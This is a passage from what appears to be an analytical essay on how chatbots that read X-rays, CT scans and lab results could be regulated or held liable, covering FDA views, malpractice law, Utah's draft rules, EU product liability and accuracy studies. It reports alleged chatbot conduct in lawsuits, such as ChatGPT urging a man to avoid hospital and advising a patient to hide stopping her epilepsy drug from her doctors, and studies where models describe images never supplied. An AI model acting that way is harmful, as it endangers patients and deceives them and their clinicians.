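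On the FDA's grid, telling the patient on Friday evening that her X-ray can wait until Monday is an instruction, and she can't check it. Adding "Talk to your doctor on Monday" doesn't make it safer, because that also tells her to wait. A chatbot's licence could have limits, as a junior clinician's does. It might allow the chatbot to explain blood values that a laboratory has already measured and to recognise when someone needs urgent care, but not to declare an X-ray normal until it had passed a test of reading X-rays. A junior also has a supervisor, but nobody checks what the chatbot tells her. The company could pay clinicians to review a sample of conversations, though they would seldom learn what a patient's X-ray showed. For now none of this applies to her, because commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's purview, according to MedTech Dive.

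Many teaching hospitals let trainee radiologists read scans overnight and have a senior radiologist check them in the morning. The emergency doctor is using a chatbot in a similar way, but nobody has tested how well it reads scans, and the hospital may not know she is using it. She is its only supervisor, and she asked it because she was unsure herself. The FDA raises a related concern when it asks whether tools pose more risk when generalists use them in place of specialists. Even if the chatbot passed a formal test, the result wouldn't automatically cover her use, because the test would apply to a finished product that receives the whole scan, and she pasted in one image. On this view, the hospital should either supply a tested AI tool for the hours when no radiologist is available or tell its staff not to use chatbots as a substitute.

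The view fits the clinic's app best. The company could benchmark the finished app, draw on the model developer's master file if there is one, and then run the app in shadow mode on the clinic's own X-rays. Doctors could then approve every draft, and later check only a sample if the app's record justified it. Some companies are already preparing such products for the FDA. MedTech Dive reports that Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners have breakthrough designations for generative tools that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. These designations speed up review but do not authorise sale. When the developer updated the underlying model, the company would have to repeat the benchmarks before the clinic relied on the new version. The clinic would also be under pressure to start sampling early, because a drafted note saves little time while a doctor still has to read every X-ray.

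## The view that liability law should settle responsibility

On this view, lawsuits and the fear of them should decide who pays for a chatbot's wrong reading. The FDA's competence tests would not apply to a chatbot that is not a medical device, but someone hurt after such a chatbot misreads an X-ray can still sue the doctor who used it or the company that built it. The judge does not first have to decide the product's intended use under device law.

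### The case for leaving it to the courts

An agency that writes rules has to guess how people will use a product, whereas a court looks at one patient, one image and one answer, and at what everyone involved knew. The advice "This can wait until Monday" is harmless to most people with a cough but could kill someone with a collapsed lung, and a trial can treat the two cases differently.

The other argument is economic. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The American judge Learned Hand had already put a similar idea into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less (B) than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L):

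B < P × L

Suppose a company could make its chatbot tell everyone who uploads a head CT to see a doctor at once, and that this would cost $2 million a year, including the unnecessary visits. If the change would prevent four injuries a year that courts value at $3 million each, the expected loss without it is $12 million a year, and the company is careless not to make it. If it would prevent one such injury every ten years, the expected loss is $300,000 a year, and the company may reasonably do nothing. The company is in the best position to find out how many injuries the change would prevent, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to do so.

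Liability law can also reach products that device regulation misses. A company can keep a product outside the EU's device rules by declaring no medical purpose, but product liability also depends on how people would foreseeably use it. In the US, a company that stays outside the FDA's system gives up a possible protection against lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. Makers of devices cleared as equivalent to older ones mostly lack that protection, and the maker of an unauthorised chatbot has none.

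### Malpractice, step by step

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty, that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her an injury.

A doctor's duty to a patient is usually easy to prove, because it arises when the doctor takes on the patient. A chatbot company has no such relationship with its users, even if the conversation resembles a consultation. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, wants to create one by statute. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article from a blog on AI in medicine, describes the Institute's model bill, under which states would license AI services as health care providers. A provider–patient relationship would exist when a patient relied on such a service for treatment. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa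 in 2026, and neither passed.

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Other doctors testify about it and the jury decides. How the standard applies to a chatbot depends on what the doctor did with it.

A doctor who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer cannot defend herself by blaming the software. The jury will ask whether a reasonable doctor would have trusted the chatbot for that task and whether the defendant checked what she could. Clinicians often miss a machine's errors, so many doctors may fail to meet this standard.

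A doctor who ignored a correct answer has a different problem, because the warning is on record. Researchers at Brown University asked 652 adults to judge a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), 56.3% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share fell to 48.8%. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

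These results come from mock jurors responding to a written case about a radiology AI program, but they suggest that a doctor who overrules software needs to be able to show how often it is wrong. Viz.ai can supply that figure for its stroke alert, but a doctor using a general chatbot to read head CTs would probably have no error rate to cite.

For now, a doctor is not liable for never consulting a chatbot, because no specialty expects doctors to use one. But following custom is not always a complete defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a young patient a simple, harmless test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age. Courts have rarely followed the decision, but patients' lawyers would cite it if a cheap tool proved reliable at detecting bleeds.

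Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain kind of brain bleed recover well if treated at once, and 20 if treated late. A patient whose doctor missed the bleed recovers badly and sues. Of the 80 late-treated patients who do badly, 20 would have done well with prompt treatment, so there is a 25% chance that the delay caused her poor recovery. Most courts require more than 50%, so she loses, even though the delay halved her chance of recovering well. Some states let patients claim for the lost chance itself.

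### The comparison with off-label prescribing

Courts have long dealt with doctors who depart from a label. In the United States, prescribing a drug off-label is not negligent in itself, and most courts do not require the doctor to tell the patient that the use is off-label. The label is evidence of what is safe, but expert witnesses can counter it with clinical trials, guidelines and common practice.

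The same test applies to a doctor who shows a chatbot a CT image, but she would have less evidence to give the jury. A doctor who prescribed Ozempic for weight loss could point to published trials and to thousands of colleagues doing the same at known doses. No comparable record exists for showing one slice of a head CT to a consumer chatbot. This lack of evidence might make the doctor using the chatbot negligent, although the lack of authorisation would not.

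Some writers doubt that courts should carry this burden even for authorised products. Davis, in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, thinks existing law does not support proper use of AI devices and proposes formal federal rules, state regulation and private oversight.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A patient who used the chatbot alone has no doctor to sue over its answer, so her claim has to be against the company. If the law treats the chatbot as a product, she can sue under strict liability, which makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was careful. If it is a service, she generally has to prove that the company was careless. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of lecture slides, notes that some people regard the product rules as "highly punitive".

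Courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that strict liability did not cover the ideas in a book. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too. A chatbot's reading of an X-ray has something in common with both the encyclopedia and the chart. It is text, but a machine produces it from the user's own data, and the user may act on it directly.

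The leading chatbot decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. *AI in Health Care* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that Character.AI and Google settled with five families in January 2026. The early ruling was by a single trial judge, so it does not bind other courts.

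### Defects and warnings

A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. The category of manufacturing defects suits chatbots poorly. Such a defect makes a product differ from what its maker intended, as when a bottled drink has glass in it, but a chatbot that misreads an X-ray is running the same software as everyone else's.

A design claim is more promising. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the patient shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. The company would probably argue that any system that reads X-rays will miss some, as radiologists do, so one wrong answer cannot prove a defect. The patient would do better to point to a specific safer design, such as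 a chatbot that explains lab values but refuses to call an X-ray normal.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who weighs the risks and informs the patient. When a patient uploads her own X-ray to a chatbot, no doctor stands between her and the company, so the company has to warn her directly. A line saying that the chatbot can make mistakes may not be enough if the company knows that it misses a particular kind of finding. Even when a doctor uses a consumer chatbot, the company has no professional label for telling her the chatbot's error rates, because it never sold her a medical product.

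### Contracts that move the cost

Hospitals and clinics often buy software under contracts that cap the seller's liability or require the buyer to cover the seller's losses (indemnification). These clauses determine who finally pays, but they do not bind the patient, who can still sue the seller. A small clinic may therefore pay for a flaw that it could not have found, which defeats the economic argument for liability.

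*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's October liability framework criticises these clauses. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organisations to negotiate for the reverse, with vendors covering losses from invented findings and under-triage (advice less urgent than the patient needs). A hospital chain may get such terms, but a two-doctor clinic probably won't.

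### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Two recent cases test these theories on health advice. Neither has reached trial, and everything below about the chatbot's conduct is an allegation.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had uploaded X-rays and lab results to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. In February 2025 he asked whether his prostate blood test result fitted a condition he had. The chatbot allegedly replied that such levels were "not typically expected" and offered to help with a treatment plan. Winters objects that it did not send him to a physician.

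In June 2025 Winters began to have severe dizzy spells. The chatbot allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner and avoid hospital. On 13 July, hours after the chatbot allegedly dismissed tenderness in his groin as minor, he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, the injury he is suing over. His doctors blamed his immobility and doubted that he had dysautonomia.

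The complaint calls ChatGPT a defective product but also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, which treats ChatGPT as a service. Lawyers may plead both, but the claims fit together awkwardly. The complaint proposes a safer design that automatically ends conversations in a medical crisis, as OpenAI allegedly already did for some copyright requests. It also alleges that ChatGPT less often advised Winters to see a professional as he used it more. Winters seeks damages and a court order pausing ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

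Causation will be difficult to prove. Emergency staff examined Winters after a dizzy spell forced him to break off a church service on 8 June, and they thought he was stable. Members of his congregation urged him to go to hospital. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he may have had clots before he started resting in the recliner, which would weaken the claim that the chatbot's advice caused them but strengthen the claim that it delayed their discovery.

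CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. ArentFox Schiff notes that by late July the court had grouped the Florida man's case with other suits under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

In October the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine by designing a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that she went from 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day to none, and that no court has tested whether this contributed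 to her death. The parents also allege that the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

An earlier suit, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, makes similar claims about drug doses. All three suits concern advice that became personal over many conversations, not a misread scan, so a verdict for the families would not show how a court would treat a single wrong answer about an X-ray.

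### AI that poses as a licensed professional

Winters also relies on licensing law. California has long banned practising medicine without a licence. Section 4999.9 of its Business and Professions Code, in force since 1 January 2026, extends the state's rules on professional titles to companies whose AI uses those titles in its advertising or answers. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the care. Under California law, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence, which the company must rebut.

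The new section will be hard for Winters to use, because his embolism happened more than five months before it took effect. It also targets false claims of being licensed. His lawyers argue that the chatbot's confident clinical manner implied a licence, but that stretches a law about "terms, letters, or phrases".

Pennsylvania has a more straightforward case. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, alleging that the company's chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one made up a physician assistant's licence number. ArentFox Schiff also lists new laws in Delaware and Tennessee which could apply to AI tools that diagnose or recommend treatment. Laws against impersonation are easy to defend, but a chatbot can misread an X-ray without claiming to be a doctor.

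### What doctors want, and what Utah has drafted

The provider groups that want developers held responsible for generative AI tools argued to the FDA in October that developers are best equipped to evaluate them, Vaidya reports. This is Calabresi's argument applied to software. It is convincing for flaws that show up only across thousands of readings, which no single doctor could notice, but much less so when a doctor pastes in one slice of a scan and asks a question the developer never invited.

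The American Medical Association's framework assigns separate duties to doctors, developers and health care organisations. Its reasoning, as summarised by Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, is that each should be accountable for its own part. However, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in November, in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, that the association was calling for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. A broad shield would give doctors less reason to check the output, even though they can often do so more easily than anyone else.

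Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft on 24 November that tries to divide the burden. The office wrote it with a state representative for the 2027 session, and the text may change. Nonalgorithmic describes how it sorts clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system drafts or suggests, and a licensed provider decides before anything happens.
- A directive system takes the clinical step first, following a pre-approved protocol, and a provider reviews it afterwards.
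- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses or handles treatment and prescriptions with no meaningful review.

A review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards or giving the reviewer too little time does not count. By this test, Nolla's acne pilot no longer has meaningful review after its first 100 patients. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary supervised agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

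Under the draft, if a clinician acts on a wrong output and the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error, the court would presume that she met the standard of care. The patient could rebut this by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. For systems that act before review, the draft would treat anyone who controls the system, including the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure it or switch it off, as a health care provider. The patient could recover the full amount from any of them.

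This division fits the view closely, but the presumption may leave a doctor safer in court with a less transparent tool. A system that gives only an answer shows fewer signs of error than one that also shows its evidence and uncertainty. Requiring developers to show such evidence would help.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has passed a law that settles the question American judges are still working out. Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A maker is liable without fault if the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. The maker cannot use a contract to avoid liability to the injured person.

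The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court presumes it was defective. A patient could therefore argue that a chatbot needed certification as a medical device and never had it, which would bring the dispute about intended purpose into the liability case.

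The directive may not cover a chatbot's wrong reading, because its preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the older rules, the Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company may argue that a wrong reading is also only bad advice, but its case is weaker than the newspaper's because the software itself generates the reading from the patient's image.

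### Objections

Courts are slow. Winters sued over GPT-4o a year after his embolism, and by then OpenAI had announced GPT-5.5 Instant, which it said cut factual problems in health answers by 71%. A verdict will therefore concern a model that the company has already improved on. Defenders of liability law answer that companies react to the risk of a lawsuit long before a verdict. ArentFox Schiff tells developers to commission outside audits and add automatic referrals to doctors, and tells health care organisations to test tools against clinicians before using them. But it is unclear from this advice whether clients follow it.

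Proving that a chatbot caused harm may be even harder than proving that a doctor did, because a patient can ignore a warning, leave out a symptom or consult other sources. But it is easier in one respect, because a saved conversation records exactly what the patient asked and what the chatbot answered, while consultations with doctors are rarely recorded that fully.

Many harms are also too small to sue over. In the earlier example of 1,000 mostly healthy people, the program raised 99 false alarms. If each led to a $400 follow-up scan and an anxious weekend, the scans would cost about $40,000 in total, but no lawyer would take any one case. Class actions and suits by state officials can combine small losses, but it is hard to put a dollar value on lost sleep.

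Liability law skews companies' incentives, because a missed stroke can bring a large claim while a needless trip to the emergency department rarely brings any. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore make its chatbot send nearly everyone to hospital. Courts also never hear from people who sought help in time because a chatbot persuaded them to. An agency can weigh those cases against the injuries, as the FDA proposes to do by counting excessive caution as an error.

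### How the three cases would go in court

If the patient has a collapsed lung and the chatbot tells her on Friday evening that her X-ray can wait, she has a plausible design or warning claim against the company. She would have to show that a different answer would have sent her to hospital in time. If the X-ray shows a slow-growing tumour and her doctor calls on Monday, the wrong answer has delayed her by only a weekend and she has no case worth bringing. The company will point to its warnings either way, and a jury may reduce her damages if she ignored them. If her doctor never calls, her better claim may be against the hospital.

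The emergency doctor is in the weakest position. If she sends a patient home because a chatbot found no bleed in one slice of a scan, other emergency doctors will probably testify that she should have waited for the radiologist or called one. If the hospital employs her, it will usually have to pay for her negligence, even if it did not know about the chatbot. Utah's presumption might help her if it covers consumer chatbots, but the patient's lawyer would argue that she knew the chatbot had analyzed only a fraction of the scan. If the chatbot did report a bleed and she dismissed it, the saved conversation would be evidence against her.

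The clinic's patient has the most possible defendants: the doctor, the clinic, the app company and perhaps the model developer. American courts generally hold a component supplier liable only if the component was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. The EU directive also covers makers of defective components. Under Utah's draft, the app is assistive as long as a doctor properly reviews each note. If the clinic gives the doctor forty drafts an hour, she can no longer review them meaningfully, and the app may move into a class that needs an agreement with the state. The app company and the clinic could then each owe the patient the full amount, regardless of how their contract divides the cost.

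## How accurately general chatbots read scans and lab results

The four views differ partly because they assume different error rates. Someone who thinks a chatbot reads an X-ray about as well as a junior doctor may be content to let users decide, while someone who thinks it reports tumours that aren't there will want proof that it is accurate before it is sold. Researchers have now tested chatbots on thousands of images and many kinds of blood test. But companies replace their models every few months, so a score is of little use without the model's name and the date.

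### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots directly with radiologists on 50 difficult images: 24 from CT scans, 13 from MRI scans and 13 X-rays. Two experienced radiologists chose the images from those submitted by doctors at several institutions. Each case had to have one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone.

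Four radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots read all 50 cases. The team used the chatbots' ordinary web pages in August 2025, with reasoning modes on, and ran every case three times. They told the chatbots to give the single most specific diagnosis, without explaining it or expressing uncertainty. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct one earned half a point.

| Reader | Score |
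|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web interface (November 2025) | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The Gemini 3 Pro result comes from a later test on the same images, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro was the first general model to beat the trainees, and it averaged 57% over three further runs through Google's programming interface. In one case showing an inflamed appendix, GPT-5 had diagnosed a bowel obstruction caused by one section of bowel sliding into another, while Gemini 3 Pro found the swollen appendix and diagnosed appendicitis.

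The lead over the trainees is only three points on a 50-case test, which could be luck. The improvement on GPT-5, which took about three months, is too large to be luck. The team planned a larger second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, with finer scoring.

The chatbots in the test had one image and no patient record, as in the emergency doctor's case. Her question is easier, though, because she only wants to know whether the scan shows a bleed.

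### Why hard cases do not give a clinic's error rate

Datta and colleagues call their test set, Radiology's Last Exam, "spectrum-biased" because they chose cases that separate experts from novices. A clinic sees a different mix. If 5% of its scans were as hard as these, and a chatbot read 30% of the hard ones and 95% of the others correctly, the chatbot's overall accuracy would be 92%. If it read only 70% of the others correctly, its overall accuracy would be 68%. Results on Radiology's Last Exam can be used to estimate accuracy on the hard scans, but the clinic's error rate depends mostly on the others.

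Every case in the test had a diagnosis to find, so the results can't show how often a chatbot calls a healthy scan diseased. Someone had also already picked out the image that showed the problem, so the test didn't measure whether a chatbot can find the few cross-sections that matter in a whole scan, which is much of a radiologist's skill.

Chatbots do better when they can choose from a list of answers. In *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026), specialists correctly answered 91.5% of 106 multiple-choice questions about brain and spine images. GPT-5 scored about 68% and Gemini 2.5 about 70%. A model's average score could stay steady over repeated runs while its answers to individual questions changed, so a patient who asks once could get a different answer on another try.

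Accuracy depends heavily on the task, even when the scans are similar. In *ClinFusion* (July 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 67% to 73% of multiple-choice questions about chest CTs. They did much worse at writing reports, which is what the clinic's app has to do. On scans from the same collection, they mentioned only 12% to 18% of the findings they should have, and most of what they did mention was wrong.

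### Reading images that are not there

A more basic flaw in many medical benchmarks is that a model can often work out the answer from the question alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 subject areas and gave the questions alone to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

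The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a skin photograph, without supplying any of the images. The team repeated each request 200 times. The model sometimes answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but more often it named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient doesn't notice that an upload has failed, the model could therefore diagnose cancer without an image.

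A model's "mirage score" on a benchmark is its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them would have a mirage score of 75%. The average across four models and six benchmarks was 70% to 80%, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without the images.

The team then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On questions not used in training, it beat every leading model that was given the images and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

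A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Models said to outperform radiologists on one need to be retested without the images, and the FDA will need to do the same if it adopts a benchmarking stage. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure, B-Clean, that evaluates models only on what the images contribute.

Their result does not show that models ignore images they receive. Radiology's Last Exam largely avoids the problem because it used the same prompt for every case, so the wording gave no clues to the answer. This may partly explain its low scores.

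A model can also look better at reading scans than it is if it has the radiologist's written report. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of ten leading models on hospital patients, in which the researchers at first accidentally supplied the radiology reports as images too small to read. Most of the models scored higher once they had readable reports, although they had the scans both times. Those higher scores may not apply to the patient on Friday evening, who may have an X-ray but no report.

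### Invented findings on chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from 220 patients. They made three requests about each X-ray: describe all the findings, say whether one particular finding is present, and list the possible diagnoses. They compared the answers with labels drawn from the original radiologists' reports. They counted an answer as wrong if it included a finding the labels did not support or left out one they did.

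| Request | GPT-5.1, answers with an error | Gemini 3 Flash, answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Is this finding present? | 30% | 21% |
| Describe all findings | 87% | 96% |
| List possible diagnoses | 97% | 97% |

For the 153 normal X-rays, 54% of GPT-5.1's answers and 89% of Gemini 3 Flash's contained an error.

These rates overstate the danger. A chatbot asked to list possible diagnoses has to name something even when the X-ray is normal, and an answer that misses one of five findings counts the same as one that misses all five. Asking a chatbot to describe all findings is a fairer test and closely matches what the clinic's app has to do.

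The yes-or-no results overstate performance because the correct answer was yes for 79% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash tended to say yes whatever the correct answer was. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was 53%, and random guessing would average 50%. GPT-5.1's average was 74%.

The six models most often invented cloudy areas in the lung, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, which are also common in real patients. They missed 71% of collapsed lungs, but only 21 of the X-rays showed one, and the figure includes results from several small, older models. Still, of all these findings, a wrong answer about a collapsed lung could do the most harm.

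### Results on newer models

Some of these results are already dated. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models released as recently as September 2026 on a task that technicians do by eye, judging whether two scans of the same brain line up. One was an MRI, which shows anatomy, and the other was a PET scan, which in this study showed deposits linked to Alzheimer's disease. The researchers showed the models each of 52 well-aligned pairs twice, once unchanged and once with the PET scan shifted or rotated, so guessing would score 50%.

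They showed the pairs either as one scan laid transparently over the other or as MRI outlines drawn on the PET scan. The table shows accuracy.

| Model | Transparent overlay, no examples | Outlines, no examples | Outlines, with two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 83% | 50% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 88% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 72% | 75% | 80% |

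With outlines, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance without examples, and two months later GPT-6 Astra was right about three-quarters of the time. The task tests close attention to edges and positions, and a model can do it without knowing what a tumour looks like, so the result provides little direct evidence about diagnosis. But one of GPT-5's mistakes on the appendicitis case was failing to locate the appendix, and a model that sees positions more accurately should make fewer such mistakes.

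None of the diagnostic studies above included GPT-6, so their error rates probably overstate those of the best current models, by an unknown amount. *CaseScope* (November 2026) tested fairly recent models on tissue samples. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the exact diagnosis in 61% of cases from teaching material and 38% of cases from an atlas. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 40% and 25%. A model's score on images from one source therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on images from another.

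### Products built for one task

A specialised product can beat a general model on its own task. Callaghan and colleagues trained two much smaller models on the outline version of the alignment test, and both eventually scored above 98%, well above any general model. When the researchers showed them the same kind of scans as transparent overlays, one model did no better than chance. This supports device regulators' practice of authorising a product for a stated task under stated conditions.

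A product made for a narrow purpose can still be inaccurate. *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (Euronews, 2026) describes a study in which apps using AI often missed the disease. A person worried about a mole may reasonably trust an app sold for checking moles more than a general chatbot, but that trust is justified only if someone has tested the app, as Viz.ai had to test its stroke alert.

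### Explaining a blood test

The laboratory has already done the measuring in a blood test. A patient might ask a chatbot to explain a value, for example that creatinine is a waste product the kidneys remove and that her result is above the normal range. She might also ask it to judge her condition, including whether her kidneys are failing and whether she can wait until Monday to see a doctor.

Chatbots now do the first task well. An early version of ChatGPT answered only about half of 65 laboratory medicine questions correctly, according to *The application and challenges of ChatGPT in laboratory medicine*. In August 2025, Ye, Qi and colleagues gave three models the blood counts of 100 patients with blood disorders at a hospital in Hangzhou, China (*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, 2026). One task was to list every value outside the normal range, and laboratory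 physicians found one invented fact among the 300 answers.

Each blood count in that study came with its normal ranges. Patients who type in a number often leave the range out, so the chatbot has to supply one. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked three older OpenAI models for the normal ranges of common tests in a healthy 30-year-old, repeating each question many times. For a typical test, the standard deviation of the answers was 16% of the average for the upper limit and 27% for the lower limit. GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-3.5. The answers varied most for tests that laboratories have not standardised, such as some tumour markers.

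Chatbots also made mistakes with units. A normal fasting glucose of 5.5 millimoles per litre is 99 milligrams per decilitre, so a number without its unit can look like an emergency. Meyer and colleagues found a model giving the normal range for haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as "0.36 to 0.45%" instead of 36% to 45%. In another answer, a model multiplied the recommended level of a transplant drug by the patient's weight, which made the upper limit 70 times too high. Meyer and colleagues recommend that chatbots refuse to interpret a result without the laboratory's own range. A patient can avoid most of these errors by uploading the whole report, as long as the chatbot reads it correctly.

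### Judging the patient

When Ye and colleagues gave the models the treating doctor's initial suspicion and asked for a diagnosis, GPT-5's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 93% of cases, DeepSeek R1's in 92% and Grok 4's in 89%. Without the doctor's suspicion, the figures fell to 79%, 77% and 72%. Even then, the models had the patient's main complaint and the findings of a physical examination, which a patient at home may not be able to provide.

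The remaining accuracy is also specific to these patients. All 100 had a blood disorder, and the researchers chose cases whose blood counts showed a characteristic pattern, excluding normal counts and subtle presentations. The test shows that a model can often tell which blood disorder a patient has, but not how often it would suspect leukaemia in someone with a cold. All three models sometimes inferred disease from a single abnormal value.

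*Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand how a patient's circumstances affect a lab result. OpenAI's o1 and the small open model Llama 3.2 each answered 99 questions about eight common blood tests. Some questions asked about the effect of a change, such as what would happen to a 61-year-old woman's blood sugar marker if she stopped smoking. Most of the expert raters approved 60 of the 66 answers to these questions, but only 45 of the 66 answers about whether a factor is associated with a higher or lower value. The raters split evenly on 13 of the other 21, so some of those questions may have had no clear answer.

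Chatbots generally do worse when information is missing. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on cases that unfolded in stages. Arya Rao, who led the study, concluded that the models are "great at naming a final diagnosis once the data is complete" but struggle early in a case. The patient on Friday evening is at that early stage. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that untrained users get less accurate help than researchers do from the same chatbots.

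Public benchmarks seldom test how chatbots read scans and lab results. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), only 5.2% of the benchmark questions analysed contained laboratory results, 3.8% contained imaging reports, and 0.6% contained text copied straight from medical records.

### The same chatbot in a clinic and at home

Most of these studies leave out healthy people, so they can't show how often a chatbot's warning would be right. Saraç, Paydaş and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, included them. They had free versions of three chatbots read the ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) of 264 children at a Turkish clinic, and three cardiologists decided which were abnormal. A chatbot has to read an ECG as an image, although an ECG is not a scan.

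ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, detected 47.9% of the abnormal ECGs and correctly identified 76.7% of the normal ones as normal. Gemini 3 detected 79.9% of the abnormal ECGs but correctly identified only 36.7% of the normal ones. Copilot scored between them on both measures.

At this clinic, 54.5% of the children had an abnormal ECG. Suppose instead that worried parents upload the ECGs of 1,000 children, 20 of which are abnormal. The table applies ChatGPT's measured sensitivity and specificity to both groups.

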